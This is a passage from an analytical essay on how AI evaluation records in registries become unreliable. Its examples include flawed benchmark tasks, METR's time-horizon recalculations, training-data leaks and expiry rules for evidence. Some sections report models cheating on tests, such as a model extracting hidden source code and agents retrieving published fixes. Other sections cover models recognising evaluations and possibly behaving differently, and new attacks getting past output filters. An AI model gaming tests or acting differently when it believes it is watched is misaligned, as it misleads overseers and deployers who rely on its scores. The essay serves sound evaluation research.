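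The registry's position would be weaker if it had invited the hospital to rely on the result. In *Hanberry v Hearst Corporation* (1969), a California court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes, but it had endorsed them to encourage people to buy them. By the same reasoning, a registry that stores records without judging them, as Every Eval Ever does, probably runs less risk than one that marks results as verified or safe.

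This may discourage registries from checking their records, because the registry that checks most may face the most claims. A small laboratory may also stop publishing if one mistake could ruin it. Holding only the hospital responsible would be no better, because the laboratory would then have little financial reason to check its grading program.

A contract can share the risk more sensibly. Accountants sometimes sign a reliance letter, which allows a named outsider to rely on a report for a stated purpose and usually caps the accountant's liability. For a fee, the laboratory could sign a similar letter confirming that the hospital may rely on the 2% result when using model A's 1 August 2026 version for patient advice. The laboratory would then have a reason to recheck the grading, and its insurer would know how much the laboratory could owe. The hospital should also keep a signed copy of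 the record from the day it made its decision. If the laboratory later corrected the 2% to 6%, the copy would show what the hospital could reasonably have known.

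## Records that mislead although the system has not changed

A record can mislead even if the hospital uses exactly the system the laboratory tested and its patients ask exactly the kinds of question in the test. The test itself may have been faulty, in which case the registry stores its errors too. Evaluators also keep finding better ways to test, so a recorded result may come from a method that has since been improved.

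### Faulty questions and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software. For each of its 500 problems, the model receives a bug report and the code of a public project, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

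In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. The tests for one problem required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report didn't mention, so correct fixes that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one bug report described a single fault, but the tests covered three.

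The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, most of which could have come from flawed problems. The audit couldn't measure the opposite error, wrong fixes that pass, because it left out the problems that o3 usually solved.

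OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

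The best model had passed 587 of the tasks (80.3%). If 30% of the tasks were broken, about 512 were sound, so at least 75 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Weak checks are the more dangerous fault in a safety test, because they make the model look safer than it is. Suppose the laboratory's grading program passed any answer that included a crisis line, even if the rest was harmful. If a clinician regraded these answers and found 20 harmful ones, the 40 failures would become 60 and the failure rate would rise from 2% to 3%. The clinician could regrade the answers only if the record included them.

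A registry could flag such faults by linking each audit to the test version it examined and showing a warning on every record that used that version. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, has a field for whether a test is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but it stays empty unless someone volunteers the information. With item-level results, users could also drop the faulty questions and recalculate the score.

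### When a new calculation changes the score

Some scores change without anyone rerunning the test. METR scores AI agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

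METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although the models and their answers had not changed. A registry that had copied a 10-hour horizon in February might have needed to change it to 8 hours in March.

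Other reasonable choices can have larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated it assuming the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the assumed results were better. This happened because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve fitted to its results. METR notes that most such alternatives give horizons within its published margins of error, which are very wide.

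GPT-5.6 Sol raised a harder problem. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The same set of attempts produced three very different horizons:

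| How METR counts attempts that involve cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The longest task in its suite takes a person no more than 30 hours, so the two higher values are extrapolations. Excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. For a company that wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating, 11.3 hours, with its wide range, is probably the better figure. The 270-hour figure mostly reflects how easily the model could get around the tests, which is useful to know but isn't evidence that it could finish a month of someone's work.

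A record should include the scoring rule, the version of the analysis code, and the outcome of each attempt, with suspected cheating marked. Users could then apply a corrected formula or a different scoring rule themselves. If a registry has only a copied score, it should at least link to the evaluator's list of corrections, such as the dated list METR keeps.

### Questions that leak into training data

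Developers train models on text and code from the web, so once a test's questions and answers are published, later training data may include them. The new model can then pass the test from memory. It might give the approved answer to a published safety question but a harmful answer to a patient who asks something slightly different.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public software projects, so both the bug reports and the real fixes were online before the test existed. To find out how much models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.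 In its written reasoning for one of these, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't mention, which it had apparently recalled from the project's release notes.

Leaks affect later models more than the first one tested. If the laboratory wrote its 2,000 questions in 2026 and kept them private until it had tested model A, model A can't have trained on them, so publishing them later doesn't make its 2% rate of harmful advice less reliable. Suppose the laboratory publishes half the questions in 2027, and a developer trains model C on data that includes them. Model C gives harmful advice on 0.5% of the published questions and 4% of the unpublished ones, so its overall rate is 2.25%. In the registry it looks about as safe as model A, although it gives harmful advice twice as often on new questions.

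A registry could show the date each question became public next to the date the model's training data ends. It could also ask for separate scores on published and unpublished questions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of them happened to suit this model. A gap like this is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a leak.

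An agent with the right tools can also look up a published answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving the fix, according to a company blog post by Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop was much smaller than 63% would suggest, presumably because the model could solve many of these tasks without looking anything up. Records of agent tests should therefore state what the model could access during the test, including the web.

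### Old results and new methods

A test result also depends on how well the evaluators drew out the model's abilities. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of games by changing two settings. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when it asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Choosing the best questions for each model separately raised the AUROC (the measure used for the sepsis models) by as much as 0.08, so the earlier results had understated the models' ability.

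Safeguard results can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a laboratory attacks model A's output filter 200 times in September 2026 and every attempt fails. By the calculation used earlier for training runs, attacks of that kind succeed less than 1.5% of the time, with 95% confidence. In December someone publishes a new kind of attack that gets past the filter half the time. The filter hasn't changed and the 1.5% limit still holds for the old attacks, but a hospital that applies it to all attacks would now greatly underestimate how often they can succeed.

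A record that a system can't do something goes out of date faster than a record that it can, even if the system stays the same. One genuine success proves that the system has an ability, and later discoveries don't change that. A claim that it lacks the ability covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of yet. If each year's new methods had a 20% chance of revealing the ability, the claim would have about a 49% chance of being disproved within three years. A recorded success may also be wrong, because the answer was leaked or the check was faulty, but that doesn't become more likely over time.

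Reviewers have raised this problem with developers' safety arguments too. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) based on a model's inability to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case stays valid and why. Some of the abilities the model lacks, such as awareness of its own situation, would also make products more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. That mainly threatens the argument's use for later models, but better methods can invalidate it even for the model already tested.

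Registries could help by recording a negative result as "not achieved with these methods and these resources by this date" instead of "can't", and by letting later evaluators add new attempts to the same entry. A claim that had held up through ten serious attempts over two years would deserve more trust than one tested only once, and the hospital could see which it had.

### Models that recognise a test

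A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does with patients. Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

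The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well a model can tell the difference, not how often it considers the question unprompted. They treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble conversations at a hospital.

Models mention the possibility of a test much less often than these scores might suggest. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned it in their written reasoning in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition tested. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

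It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies in which it does. Strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. What a model learns about evaluations during training may also make it act more safely, even if it never mentions being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

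*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust its own results.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This matters most for results on tendencies, because they are meant to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it. In an invented example, model A recognises three-quarters of the laboratory's questions as a test and gives harmful advice on 1% of those and 5% of the rest. The recorded rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. If the model mistakes only a tenth of real patients' questions for a test, its rate at the hospital is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. The recorded rate could also be too high, because a model may behave worse in a simulation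 if it treats the consequences as unreal. Without further evidence, the hospital can't correct the 2% for this effect, but it can leave a margin for error and give more weight to failures seen in real use than to a good test score.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Their software works with any test written for Inspect, the harness in the hospital example, so the laboratory could add this figure with little extra work. A high figure wouldn't mean the 2% is wrong, but it would be another reason to check the 2% against questions from the hospital's own past messages.

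### Fifty deployers and one flawed record

Reusing a test result adds the risk that everyone who relies on it will miss the same problem. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem in a system. If 50 hospitals rely on one record, there is an 80% chance that all of them learn of the problem and a 20% chance that none does. If each hospital ran its own independent test, ten would still miss the problem on average, but about 40 would find it and could warn the others. With just two independent tests, the chance that both miss it is 4%.

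Tests are rarely fully independent. Fifty hospitals that used the same questions and the same AI judge would mostly make the same mistakes. If half of each test's 20% chance of missing the problem came from a fault that all the tests shared, no number of tests could bring the overall chance of missing it below 10%.

SWE-bench Pro is a real example. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, would track models on this test because it gave a clearer signal than SWE-bench Verified. CAIS tested every model itself with the same set-up. This kept differences between harnesses from affecting the results, but it didn't remove the effect of broken tasks, which were the same for every model.

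Yet the faults were also found because so many people used the test. OpenAI had recommended it and developers reported scores on it, so an audit with five engineers per task was worth paying for. Nobody would audit 50 private tests so thoroughly. At the earlier estimate of about $6,700 to run and grade the patient advice test, 50 hospitals would spend about $335,000 if each ran its own copy. A small part of that money would pay for a careful review of the questions and for two more laboratories to write and run their own tests.

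This seems the better use of the money, as long as the extra tests use different questions and graders from the first. One well-checked record accompanied by two different tests would expose more errors than 50 reruns. Registries are far from offering this, since nearly all the results on Evaluation Cards have a single reporter. They could at least show which records share questions, a harness or a judge, and how many organisations rely on each record. Evaluators could then next test a record that many deployers use and nobody has checked.

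### Expiry dates, recalls and spot checks

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, propose that every score carry an expiry date. They suggest that labels from crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study with human graders for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. An expired result would count as "uncertain, not disproved". They acknowledge that teams might rerun a test just to renew its date, but reply that a rerun wouldn't turn weak evidence into strong evidence. They chose these periods by judgement and haven't tested them on real results.

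*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), however, argues that age alone doesn't determine a result's value, since an old result is still evidence about the system that the evaluator tested. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes basing the time between reviews on how fast each kind of evidence has been found to decay. That would be more accurate, but somebody would first have to measure the decay, and registries don't yet collect data on what happened after people relied on a record. Until they do, rough review dates that differ by type of claim are a reasonable substitute. The hospital might review "no attack succeeded" every three months and the 2% figure every year, and set no date for "can do it".

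In aviation, the expiry of evidence depends more on events than on dates. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the rules for software tools used to build aircraft systems treat old evidence as invalid after certain changes until the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper claims that no AI governance document states its own expiry conditions in this way, though the EU Code's triggers for new evaluations come fairly close.

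*R-BED* (2026) combines dates with events. It describes a register in which each piece of evidence has a review date, an optional final expiry date and a list of events that could invalidate it. Depending on the event, the owner only notes it, asks a person to review the evidence, or retests. The events in *R-BED* are changes to the system, such as a new tool or prompt. A registry could add events that happen outside the system:

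| Event | Effect on the hospital's record for model A |
|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes its questions | None, but records for models trained later get a warning |
| A new attack defeats similar filters | Retest the safeguards; the 2% stands |
| An audit finds faults in some questions | Recalculate from the stored answers |
| The grading program turns out to be wrong | Recall the record and regrade the answers |
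| The review date passes | Someone checks whether any of these events has happened |

A recall differs from a correction because it reaches people who have already acted on the record. Sending one requires a list of those people, so deployers would need to register when they rely on a result. The list could stay private, since some deployers won't want competitors to know which models they use. The notice should give the old figure, the new one if there is one, and the urgency. If the 2% became 6%, the hospital might want to suspend the assistant the same day.

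Spot checks could find faults before anyone is harmed. Rerunning the same questions through the same grading program would reproduce the same error, so a check has to change something. A second clinician could regrade a random 200 of the laboratory's 2,000 stored answers in under seven hours. If the recorded rate of 2% is right, about four of them will be harmful. The registry could investigate whenever the clinician found nine or more. This would cause a false alarm no more than about 2% of the time, and would catch a true rate of 6% about 85% of the time.

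Regrading works only if the laboratory kept the answers, and nobody can generate new ones once the developer has withdrawn the model. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months, but doesn't require them to keep the exact version of the model available to run.
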